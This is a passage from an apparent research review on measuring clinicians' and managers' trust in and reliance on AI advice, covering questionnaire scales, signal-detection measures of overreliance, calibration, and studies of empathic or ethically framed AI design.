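For a test of ethical design, the Jian scale has a more serious fault. Integrity and reliability count towards the same trust score, so a researcher who sees only the score cannot tell which quality changed. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people short stories about AI systems that had performed well or badly, and another 270 people stories about systems that had acted with or without integrity. Good performance raised scores by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, and integrity raised them by 1.5 to 2.5.

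The stories about integrity also varied the quality of the advice. In one, an assistant put sponsored phone plans at the top of its list and the user overpaid, while the honest assistant found the best plan. The experiment therefore can't show how much integrity would raise trust if the advice stayed the same.

### Separate scores for performance and morality

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) gives separate average scores for performance trust and moral trust. In its first version (Ullman and Malle, 2019), users rate 16 words or phrases from 0 to 7. Eight concern performance trust, including "reliable", "consistent", "skilled" and "competent". The other eight concern moral trust, including "principled", "has integrity", "sincere" and "candid". Users can also tick "Does Not Fit", which counts as a missing answer.

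The second version has 20 items, four for each of five qualities: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Malle and Ullman explain in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) that it grew out of a study in which 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into groups of their own choosing. The labels people gave their groups matched the five qualities. Its designers intended it for robots, but researchers have since used it for chatbots, for example in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

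Invented ratings show why the separation matters. Suppose physicians rate a plain model and an ethically designed one that gives exactly the same advice:

| Quality (four items, up to 28 points) | Plain version | Ethical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 18 | 18 |
| Competent | 18 | 18 |
| Ethical | 14 | 20 |
| Transparent | 15 | 19 |
| Benevolent | 13 | 21 |
| **Sum (up to 140)** | **78** | **96** |

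The sum rises by 23%, so a developer could truthfully report that ethical design increased trust by nearly a quarter, even though the physicians don't think the ethical version is any more reliable or competent than the plain one. If they also accepted more of its wrong advice, a shift of responsibility would be a more likely explanation than a halo effect. The sum also gives moral trust more weight than performance trust, because 12 of the 20 items measure moral trust.

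Ratings of different aspects of trust also diverge in practice. In an experiment reported in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), participants rated a social robot as more benevolent at the second measurement than at the first, but as less reliable and competent. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports that non-binary participants trusted a language model's performance more than women did, but trusted its morality about as little.

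The measure has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, gives the second version only three of 13 points on a checklist, partly because the published paper doesn't list the final items. Ullman's doctoral dissertation gives more detail. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that sorting words is a weak test of how people will rate a machine they are using.

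Researchers should also report how many people ticked "Does Not Fit" for each version. A physician who agrees with Hatherley that machines have no motives may tick it for "sincere" and "benevolent". The moral average then comes only from colleagues who think such words can apply to software.

### Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis

Papers usually defend a scale with a figure called Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how far people who give one item a high rating also give the others high ratings. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, it is:

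$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Researchers generally regard a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 as good. But a longer scale gets a higher alpha even if its items are no better. If the average correlation between items is 0.5, a three-item scale has an alpha of 0.75 and a 12-item scale has an alpha of 0.92.

A scale can also have a high alpha while measuring two things. For example, if a scale has four items about performance and four about morality, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0.3 between the groups, its alpha is 0.88. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) reports the same alpha for a real eight-item scale. Respondents rate their main language model from 0 to 10 on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability, and researchers add the ratings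 to get a score out of 80. A model's score could rise by 20 points without anyone thinking it more truthful.

Factor analysis is better at finding such groups. It finds sets of items whose ratings correlate more strongly with each other than with the other items' ratings. Each set suggests an underlying attitude, or factor. In the invented example, it would find two factors. Researchers can derive the groups from the data or test groupings they chose in advance, as Scharowski and colleagues did.

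However, factor analysis usually relies on differences between people, while a test of ethical design measures how ratings change. Taller people tend to be heavier, so height and weight might look like a single factor, but a diet changes only weight. Malle and Ullman report that their five subscales often correlate above 0.5 and usually reduce to two factors. Yet when people learned that an agent was kind, their benevolence ratings changed more than their other ratings. So it makes sense to keep the subscale scores separate even when they correlate.

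Neither statistic measures behaviour. If some physicians answered every item with a four and the rest answered every item with a six, alpha would be perfect, but it would not show which of them would order adenosine for the woman with asthma.

### Scales made for language models

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire designed for trust in language models, in which people rate six statements from 1 to 5. Three statements measure "closeness" and cover dismay if conversations with the model suddenly stopped, an expectation that it will respond caringly to worries about wellbeing, and time spent improving prompts. The other three measure what the researchers call "reliance" and cover whether careless work by the model makes one's job harder, whether one has the final say, and whether one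 trusts models more than other people. Like the first three, the reliance statements record what people say about themselves, not what they do with advice.

The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and validated the scale on the 521 who had used a language model. Alpha was 0.89 for closeness and 0.78 for reliance. But the two factors correlated at 0.94, so they are almost impossible to tell apart. The researchers also dropped the only statement about competence and precision, because it belonged to both factors.

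One of the remaining statements is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Agreeing with it raises the reliance score, so a physician who insists on making the final decision is scored as more trusting. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to the first half of the sentence. The scale also measures trust in language models in general, so it is unsuitable for comparing two versions of one product.

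Other scales fill particular gaps. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes a 19-item scale with a separate score for the developers' intentions. It would suit anyone who thinks trust in a machine is really trust in the people behind it. TrAAIT is designed for clinicians. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as covering the credibility of the information, the system's performance and the value of the application. A researcher testing ethical design would have to add moral items to it.

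For most such tests, the second version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust is the best of these instruments despite its faults, because it measures the two kinds of trust separately. The distrust items from the Jian scale are a useful addition. Researchers validated both scales mainly on members of the public recruited online, so a trial with physicians or managers should check whether the items still group the same way, if it has enough participants.

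### Short ratings after each case

A short questionnaire is easier for clinicians to repeat after every patient. McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three items, which cover the user's confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the user can trust it. Users rate each item from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.97 in two studies with about 90 people each. None of the items mentions integrity, but scores rose almost as much with stories about the assistant's integrity as with stories about its performance. The short scale therefore can't separate moral trust from performance trust either. McGrath and colleagues recommend it for repeated use, but each of their participants completed it only once.

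Malle and Ullman offer a 10-item short form of their measure for tracking changes over time, but they accept that one question may be enough when the task is specific. After a drug recommendation, a researcher could ask the clinician, "How likely is it that this recommendation is right for this patient, from 0 to 100?" A manager could be asked the same question about a recommendation for a particular budget line. The researcher can later compare the answer with whether the recommendation was right, which is impossible with a rating of sincerity.

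### Whether the scores predict behaviour

In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intention to use a system. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because people rated trust and intention one after the other, about a system they had only read about. One of the intention items was "I would follow the system's recommendation," and someone who has just reported trusting the system will probably agree with that. The researchers call for tests against actual behaviour.

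Studies of clinicians could supply such tests, but few collect the necessary data. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Twenty measured clinicians' attitudes to the AI, 18 measured their decisions and 33 measured their performance with it. Only five measured all three. In two studies, clinicians who began with a negative view of AI agreed with it less often, which suggests that attitudes matter, but in another, initial attitudes made no difference to decisions.

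Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found the same gap in a larger set of 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and six measured calibration, with some using more than one method. Trust, or something close to it such as willingness to adopt the system, rose in 28 of the 57. Strong and colleagues conclude that the research can't show how far, or in which direction, stated trust differs from actual reliance. They recommend measuring ratings, behaviour and calibration together.

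Researchers who report a rise in trust may mean different things by the word. Mertz and colleagues reviewed 40 healthcare studies and found that only 15 defined trust, each differently.

### When to ask, and in what order

A trial of ethical design could ask its questions at four points:

| When | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Before first use | General tendency to trust machines; expectations of this system; confidence in one's own skill at the task |
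| After each case | How likely the advice is to be right; confidence in one's own decision |
| At the end of the session | Performance trust, moral trust and distrust; then intention to use the system; then who would have to answer for an error |
| After several weeks of use | The end-of-session questions again, in the same words |

The first set of questions should cover the tendency to trust machines, because the tendency to trust other people is a poor predictor of trust in AI. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, trust in other people was unrelated to trust in AI, while the tendency to trust machines correlated with trust in all three systems that performed well. The last set shows whether early impressions of a system's character persist after people see it make errors.

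Questionnaires should ask about self-confidence separately from trust. Eight of the 20 attitude studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured confidence in the AI or in decisions made with its help. A physician may be sure of such a decision because she trusts the model, or because she had already reached the same diagnosis. Intention to use also differs from trust, and *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) separates them for that reason. A manager may intend to keep using a budgeting assistant she distrusts, because it saves her an hour and her employer has paid for it.

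Users should record their decision before they rate the advice, since a question about trust could change what they decide. In the longer questionnaire, trust items should come before questions about intention. Ullman and Malle advise presenting their items in blocks, with one item from each quality per block, so that users don't rate all the moral words together.

A user who has just rated a system as principled may be inclined to rate it as competent too. Researchers can check for this by giving a random group of users only the performance questions. If the ethical version gets higher competence ratings only from users who also rated its morals, the questionnaire produced the apparent halo effect.

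## Measure reliance against the correctness of the advice

A questionnaire can show that physicians find a model principled, but the physician treating the woman with asthma still has to decide whether to accept the recommendation of adenosine. To measure reliance, researchers need cases with known answers, a mix of right and wrong recommendations, and a record of how each user responded to each recommendation. They also have to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because a user who accepts everything gets a perfect score when all the advice is right.

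### A test with 68 health professionals

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, ran a test of this kind with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant judged 21 short fictional cases, ten with a correct recommendation and 11 with a deliberately wrong one. They read a description of the patient and a language model's diagnosis and recommendation, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. Participants learned whether the recommendation was right only after submitting their answers, and they gained ten points for a good decision or lost ten for a bad one.

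| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| Wrong | 374 | 374 | 748 |

The basic measures come straight from this table:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}} = \frac{374}{748} = 50\%$$

$$\text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}} = \frac{112}{680} = 16.5\%$$

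$$\text{appropriate decisions} = \frac{568 + 374}{1{,}428} = 66\%$$

Participants would have made appropriate decisions 48% of the time by accepting every recommendation and 52% of the time by rejecting every one. They did better than either rule, but not by much.

Their trust scores were about 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for the case's position, its perceived difficulty and differences between participants. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that these users could tell good advice from bad, even though they accepted half of the bad advice.

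The study does not show that people knowingly accepted advice they distrusted. Choudhury and colleagues compared averages and did not test whether a participant's trust in a recommendation predicted their decision about it. The trust score also overlapped with the decision, since one of its three questions was about acting on the recommendation, which participants had just accepted or rejected.

In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between right and wrong advice was 0.70 points wider among participants with more than ten years' experience. It was 0.33 points narrower on cases that participants found harder. The sample is too small to confirm either difference, but the second would be worrying if it were real, because clinicians have most reason to want advice on hard cases.

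The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences. Of the 113 participants, 45 were ineligible or left incomplete records. GPT-4, now an old model, drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and one physician approved them. Most participants were nurses, who do not ordinarily make all primary care diagnoses or prescribe independently. The order of right and wrong recommendations was fixed, so some of the difference in trust may come from the particular cases.

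Half the participants had 45 seconds for each case, and this group left 50 decisions blank. The researchers counted the blanks as rejections. If the blanks are excluded, overreliance is 51.7%, underreliance is 13.2% and the share of appropriate decisions is 67%. The overall result hardly changes, but nearly a quarter of the recorded rejections of correct advice were blanks. Later studies should count blanks separately, because a clinician who runs out of time has not decided that the advice is wrong.

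The study's most important limitation for a hospital is that the advice was wrong more often than right. No hospital would knowingly buy such a system, and people may treat advice differently when errors are rare.

### Sensitivity and bias

Users may accept more correct advice because they have become better at recognising it, or because they have started accepting more advice overall. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two changes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice, counting a hit when a user accepts correct advice and a false alarm when a user accepts incorrect advice.

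Suppose every recommendation gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but the two groups overlap, and the user accepts anything that seems sounder than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

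$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative *c* means the user leans towards accepting advice, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting it.

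In the nurse study, *H* was 568/680, or 83.5%, and *F* was 50%. Their positions on the curve are 0.98 and 0, which gives:

$$d' = 0.98 - 0 = 0.98, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.98 + 0) = -0.49$$

As a group, the participants had some ability to recognise wrong advice but clearly tended to accept whatever advice they saw. Without the blank answers, the figures are 1.08 and −0.58.

The same formulas give the three predictions about ethical design a more exact form. These are the invented acceptance rates used earlier to illustrate them:

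| Prediction | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Halo effect | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Responsibility shift | 72% | 42% | 0.78 | −0.19 |

A halo effect moves the cut-off but barely changes sensitivity, because thinking well of the model doesn't help users tell its good answers from its bad ones. Better case-by-case calibration raises sensitivity. A shift of responsibility can lower it, since users who stop opening the records lose information that would have exposed errors. A trial of ethical design should therefore report both sensitivity and the cut-off, *c*. If only *c* has changed, the design has made users more likely to follow the advice without making them better at judging it.

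When most advice is right, users can raise a single score for "appropriate reliance" by accepting more advice, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice.

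With only ten right recommendations per person, many people will accept all ten, and the formula for *d′* then gives infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases. A nurse who accepted all ten right recommendations and five of the 11 wrong ones would get rates of 10.5/11 and 5.5/12, for a *d′* of about 1.8. Such individual estimates are rough, but averaging them is usually better than pooling everyone's answers, because pooling people with different cut-offs tends to make them look less sensitive than they are. The calculation for the nurse study had to use pooled answers.

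### When most of the advice is right

Suppose a hospital's model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and its users accept and reject advice at the rates found in the nurse study. They would accept 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations and reject about 156 of the 950 right ones. That makes about 181 inappropriate decisions, compared with 50 for a user who accepted every recommendation.

These rates may well not carry over. Users who see that the model is usually right have good reason to lower their cut-off for accepting its advice, and they may check it less. If their sensitivity stayed at 0.98 but they now accepted 95% of right advice, they would also accept about 75% of wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, they would reject 48 right recommendations and accept 37 wrong ones. Their sensitivity could also change. The nurse study used deliberately wrong recommendations, and a good model's occasional errors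 may be harder to spot. But a physician working in her own specialty may spot more errors than a nurse judging an unfamiliar kind of case.

Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. Let *k* be the harm of accepting a wrong recommendation, measured against the harm of rejecting a right one:

$$\text{total harm} = k \times \text{wrong advice accepted} + \text{right advice rejected}$$

| Users' behaviour, per 1,000 cases | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Harm if *k* = 1 | Harm if *k* = 10 |
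|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as the nurse study | 25 | 156 | 181 | 406 |
| Same sensitivity, lower cut-off | 37 | 48 | 85 | 418 |
| Accept everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as harmful as rejecting a right one, blind acceptance does best. The rates in the nurse study lead to less harm than blind acceptance once accepting a wrong recommendation is a little over six times as harmful.

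*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a general rule for the best cut-off. Applied to the acceptance of advice, and with harm standing for everything that a wrong decision costs, the rule is:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{right})} \times k, \qquad c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

The user should accept a recommendation when the impression it makes is at least *β\** times as likely to come from right advice as from wrong advice. In the nurse study, the points system weighted both errors equally, so the best cut-off was about 0.10, slightly towards rejection. The participants' cut-off was −0.49, which means they accepted advice too readily. The best cut-off would have raised the share of appropriate decisions only from 66% to about 69%, because most of the remaining errors came from limited sensitivity.

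For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same cut-off of −0.49 would be best if *k* were about 12. Users with this cut-off would be too suspicious if *k* were lower and too accepting if it were higher. They may therefore be relying too much on one system and too little on another.

The harm from an error depends on the case as well as the kind of error. Adenosine could be dangerous for the woman with asthma, while rejecting verapamil might delay her treatment by a few minutes as the physician looks up the guideline. In another emergency, that delay might be the greater danger. A manager who rejects a correct budget line may lose an hour. Clinicians or finance staff should set the weights for these errors before anyone sees the results, and researchers should also publish the unweighted counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

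### What the user would have done without advice

Accepting advice isn't always a result of the advice. The physician may have decided on the same drug before the model answered. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people to decide, then showing them the advice and letting them decide again. Their two measures use only cases in which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at the start:

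$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switches to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the user was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. An invented example shows what we learn by also recording the decision a doctor makes before seeing the advice. Dr Adams and Dr Brown each judge 20 cases with two possible answers, and the model is right in ten of them.

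| | Dr Adams | Dr Brown |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted, of 10** | **8** | **8** |
| Had already chosen the right answer | 7 | 4 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| **Wrong advice accepted, of 10** | **4** | **4** |
| Had already made the same mistake | 4 | 1 |
| Gave up a right answer | 0 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | **33%** | **67%** |
| **Relative self-reliance** | **100%** | **67%** |

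Both physicians were right in 13 cases before the advice and 14 after it, and they accepted right and wrong advice equally often. But Dr Brown gave up three right answers on the model's advice and Dr Adams gave up none, which their final decisions alone would not show. In the four cases where Dr Adams accepted wrong advice, she would have been wrong anyway. She would benefit from taking the model's advice more often, while Dr Brown needs help recognising its errors.

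The example also shows why published figures for "overreliance" can be hard to compare. Dr Brown accepted 40% of the wrong advice and abandoned 33% of the right answers that the advice contradicted. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define overreliance as right answers abandoned divided by all initial disagreements, which gives 3 out of 15, or 20%, for her. They reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed set of measures. Twenty of the studies used lay people or online workers, so there is little evidence about how these measures work with professionals.

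When Berger and colleagues looked only at cases where users initially disagreed with the advice, users appeared much less compliant than the nurse study suggests. Their ten datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions, including some by dermatologists and by specialists looking for lesions during colonoscopy. People who were wrong at first switched to right advice in 34% of cases, while those who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice in 80%. Treating the 34% as the hit rate and the remaining 20% as the false-alarm rate gives a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which indicates a tendency to reject advice. The nurse study could not exclude cases in which participants already agreed with the model, so its 50% may include many errors they would have made on their own.

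In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system, and then rated their trust in it. The four trust items covered reliability but also whether the AI had the user's best interests in mind. Participants with higher trust followed more of the correct advice (higher relative AI reliance) and more of the incorrect advice (lower relative self-reliance), as a halo effect would predict. The associations were small, and the experiment did not manipulate trust, so it cannot show that trust caused the difference.

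Asking people to decide before they see the advice makes them think about the case, which may reduce overreliance but may also attach them to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest this attachment as a reason why participants without explanations switched to correct advice only 30% of the time. In ordinary work, a physician may open the model before she has formed a view. One alternative is to have similar physicians judge the same cases without AI and use their answers to estimate what she would have decided. This leaves her task undisturbed but gives only a probability for each case. Both methods require a correct answer, which is harder to supply for moral advice because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes, there may be no single one.

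### Estimates, drafts and checking

Managers often receive a number or a document, and they can accept part of it. For numbers, researchers on advice use a measure called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A manager expects temporary staff to cost $400,000 next year. The model forecasts $500,000, and she settles on $450,000. Her weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the forecast. If the real cost turns out to be $480,000, the advice cut her error from $80,000 to $30,000. If it is $410,000, the advice raised her error from $10,000 to $40,000. The weight is the same in both cases, so a second figure is needed to show how far the final estimate moved towards the truth or away from it. The weight is also undefined when her first estimate equals the advice.

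Documents are harder to score because a language model's output can be partly correct, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out. An evaluator can score each statement or budget line instead of the whole document. Suppose a draft budget has 40 lines, five of them wrong, and the manager corrects three of the five but also changes two that were right. If corrected errors count as hits and needless changes as false alarms, her *d′* is about 1.7 after the correction for small numbers. The lines also need weights for harm, as clinical cases do, because one of the errors she missed might be the one-off grant counted as annual income.

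An evaluator can also deliberately leave something out of the AI's draft to check whether people think about what they copy. In Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people planned events such as a staff retreat and could use a plan written by a language model. The researchers had removed a key step from every plan, and they measured reliance by how closely a participant's text resembled the model's. People who chose to see the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check it thoroughly and missed important information. In a second study, which randomly assigned people to see advice or not, seeing it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

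Checking should be measured separately because it can decline before any harm appears. A log can record whether the physician opened the allergy list or the guideline before deciding, and how long she spent there. Comparing cases with right and wrong advice shows whether she checks more often when the advice is wrong. If she opens the guideline in half of cases whether the advice is right or wrong, her checking is routine. If she opens it in 40% of cases with right advice and 80% of those with wrong advice, something is alerting her to possible errors. But opening a page does not prove that she read it, and the log won't show whether she asked a colleague.

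Asking users how much they rely on an AI system is a weak substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice was 0.43, so their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less.

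### Users' confidence and the model's accuracy

Recording only whether users accept or reject advice leaves out how confident they were. A physician who accepts a recommendation at 55% confidence is more likely to watch for trouble than one who accepts it at 99%. If users rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each case, researchers can check whether it is too high overall and whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

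Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both. To find out whether confidence was at the right level, they sorted answers into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average difference, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

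Here *n* is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total. The physician who gives 70% confidence to every answer from a 70%-accurate model has an error of zero. The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the user was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does giving every answer 70% confidence.

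In their first experiment, people without special expertise read an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for the users' estimates. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their ordinary explanations did not convey. On multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated the models' accuracy.

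Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a short statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". An ethically designed model that adds paragraphs about consent and the family could raise confidence through length alone. A trial would have to keep answers the same length to rule this out.

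People did respond to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by selecting responses in which the two agreed. Users' calibration error fell and their AUC rose. Of the results in these studies, this one best supports the idea that a duty of candour could improve discrimination, and developers can test for this kind of behaviour. But the participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because they could see that the model was unsure but did not know enough to do better. A physician with a guideline, a colleague or time for another test may be able to use the warning, but a manager with no access to the ledger may not.

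The benefit also depends on how closely the model's stated doubt tracks its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies in which models' confidence separated right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, a model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Five models did worse than one that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly. A hospital that wants its model to express doubt should first measure the AUC of those expressions on its own cases, since doubt expressed at the wrong moments would lead physicians to check the wrong recommendations.

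## Judge the evidence that ethical or caring design raises trust

Searches of PubMed and arXiv in December 2026 found no experiment that varied an AI system's professional ethics and gave clinicians or managers both right and wrong advice from it. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but researchers close to the question do not seem to know of one. In October 2026, two groups discussed in a medical journal whether a caring system makes wrong advice harder to reject, and both described testing this as future work.

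Researchers have run parts of the test in separate studies. Choudhury and colleagues varied whether the advice given to nurses and physicians was right, and Yan and colleagues varied whether physicians could see a model use tools, but neither group varied the AI's ethics. According to Jackson and colleagues, research on AI-assisted medical decisions has mostly examined explanations and clinicians' level of expertise. The experiments closest to testing ethics varied a caring manner, shared values, moral advice, warnings or certificates, and nearly all their participants were students or members of the public. These experiments are evidence by analogy, and their value to a hospital depends on how closely the feature tested resembles professional ethics and on whether the researchers recorded what users did with the advice.

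### A caring manner

Empathy is only a small part of professional ethics, but the most relevant medical experiment is about empathy. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, Zhang, Bae and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a system that predicts from phone and wristband data whether a cannabis user is intoxicated. Users could ask either version to explain its predictions. The basic version answered through a standard GPT-4 model, which is now old. The empathic version also estimated the user's mood from a webcam and from what they typed. A second GPT-4 model, trained on counselling conversations, then guided the wording of the answer. If the user seemed stressed or unsure, the answer became more detailed and supportive.

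Thirty-three people tried both versions and rated each from 1 to 10 on 20 questions. On the two questions about trust and reliability, the empathic version averaged 7.85 and 7.79, compared with 5.91 and 6.12 for the basic version. These are large differences, but only four participants were clinicians. Twenty were master's or doctoral students, and 11 of the 33 had no medical experience.

The empathic version scored higher on all 20 questions, including some that have little to do with empathy, as a halo effect would produce. Participants thought it interpreted the data more accurately (7.61 against 6.09), although both versions used the same prediction model. They were happier with its response time (6.67 against 5.21), although it ran an extra model before each answer.

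Other explanations are possible. The extra model changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so some answers may have been better. Participants could probably also guess which version the researchers had built to succeed, because only that one used the webcam. Self-reported stress fell only slightly more with the empathic version (0.84 points on average) than with the basic one (0.76 points). A few participants found the replies so supportive that they no longer dealt with the clinical question.

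In their letter *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, Sorin and Klang (2026) write that empathy can make correct advice easier to accept but "may also make wrong advice harder to reject." Zhang and colleagues measured ratings of trust but not whether users made better decisions or spotted errors. They tested the prediction model separately, on three cannabis users, but that test does not show whether the extra trust was deserved. The letter also cites a review of 12 studies of empathy in language models, 11 of which assessed empathy subjectively.

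Sorin and Klang anticipate the reply that empathy raises trust by helping people understand the advice. They argue that users should then accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice, whereas if empathy only persuades, they will accept more of both. Measuring both sensitivity (*d′*) and the cut-off (*c*) would distinguish these effects. Their letter cites one study in which inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse and another in which empathic health chatbots seemed warmer and more trustworthy. They acknowledge that neither study shows empathy leading anyone to accept wrong clinical advice.

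In *Authors' Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) largely agree with the objection. They confirm that they did not vary whether the advice was correct or measure decision accuracy, error detection or reliance, so their data "neither demonstrate nor rule out" overreliance caused by empathy. They also defend their attention to delivery, arguing that people often consult decision support because they cannot tell for themselves whether advice is right, and that they may ignore accurate information if it is confusing or too technical. This is a good reason to improve explanations, but it also strengthens the objection, because users who cannot judge the advice have little to go on except how it is delivered.

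### Shared values and stated integrity

*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021), an earlier study by Mehrotra and colleagues, examined value similarity, which is closer to ethics. In it, 89 people worked through a hostage-rescue scenario with five software agents whose values resembled their own to different degrees. Participants gave higher trust ratings to agents whose values they rated as more similar to their own.

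In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (2024), Mehrotra and colleagues examined whether people's trust was appropriate. In their study, 160 people estimated the calories on a plate of food with help from an AI agent. The agent's explanations stressed honesty about its abilities, transparency about its process, or fairness, which included openness about possible bias in its data. Explanations that were explicit about bias led to appropriate trust more often than the other two kinds. But honesty did the most to raise people's ratings of trust and to restore them after a fall. A designer who relied on the ratings alone would therefore not have chosen the explanation that most often led to appropriate trust.

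The calorie experiment comes closest to testing whether displays of integrity improve calibration, but its participants were lay people and the stakes were low. It also fits the argument that duties of candour are more likely than other duties to improve discrimination.

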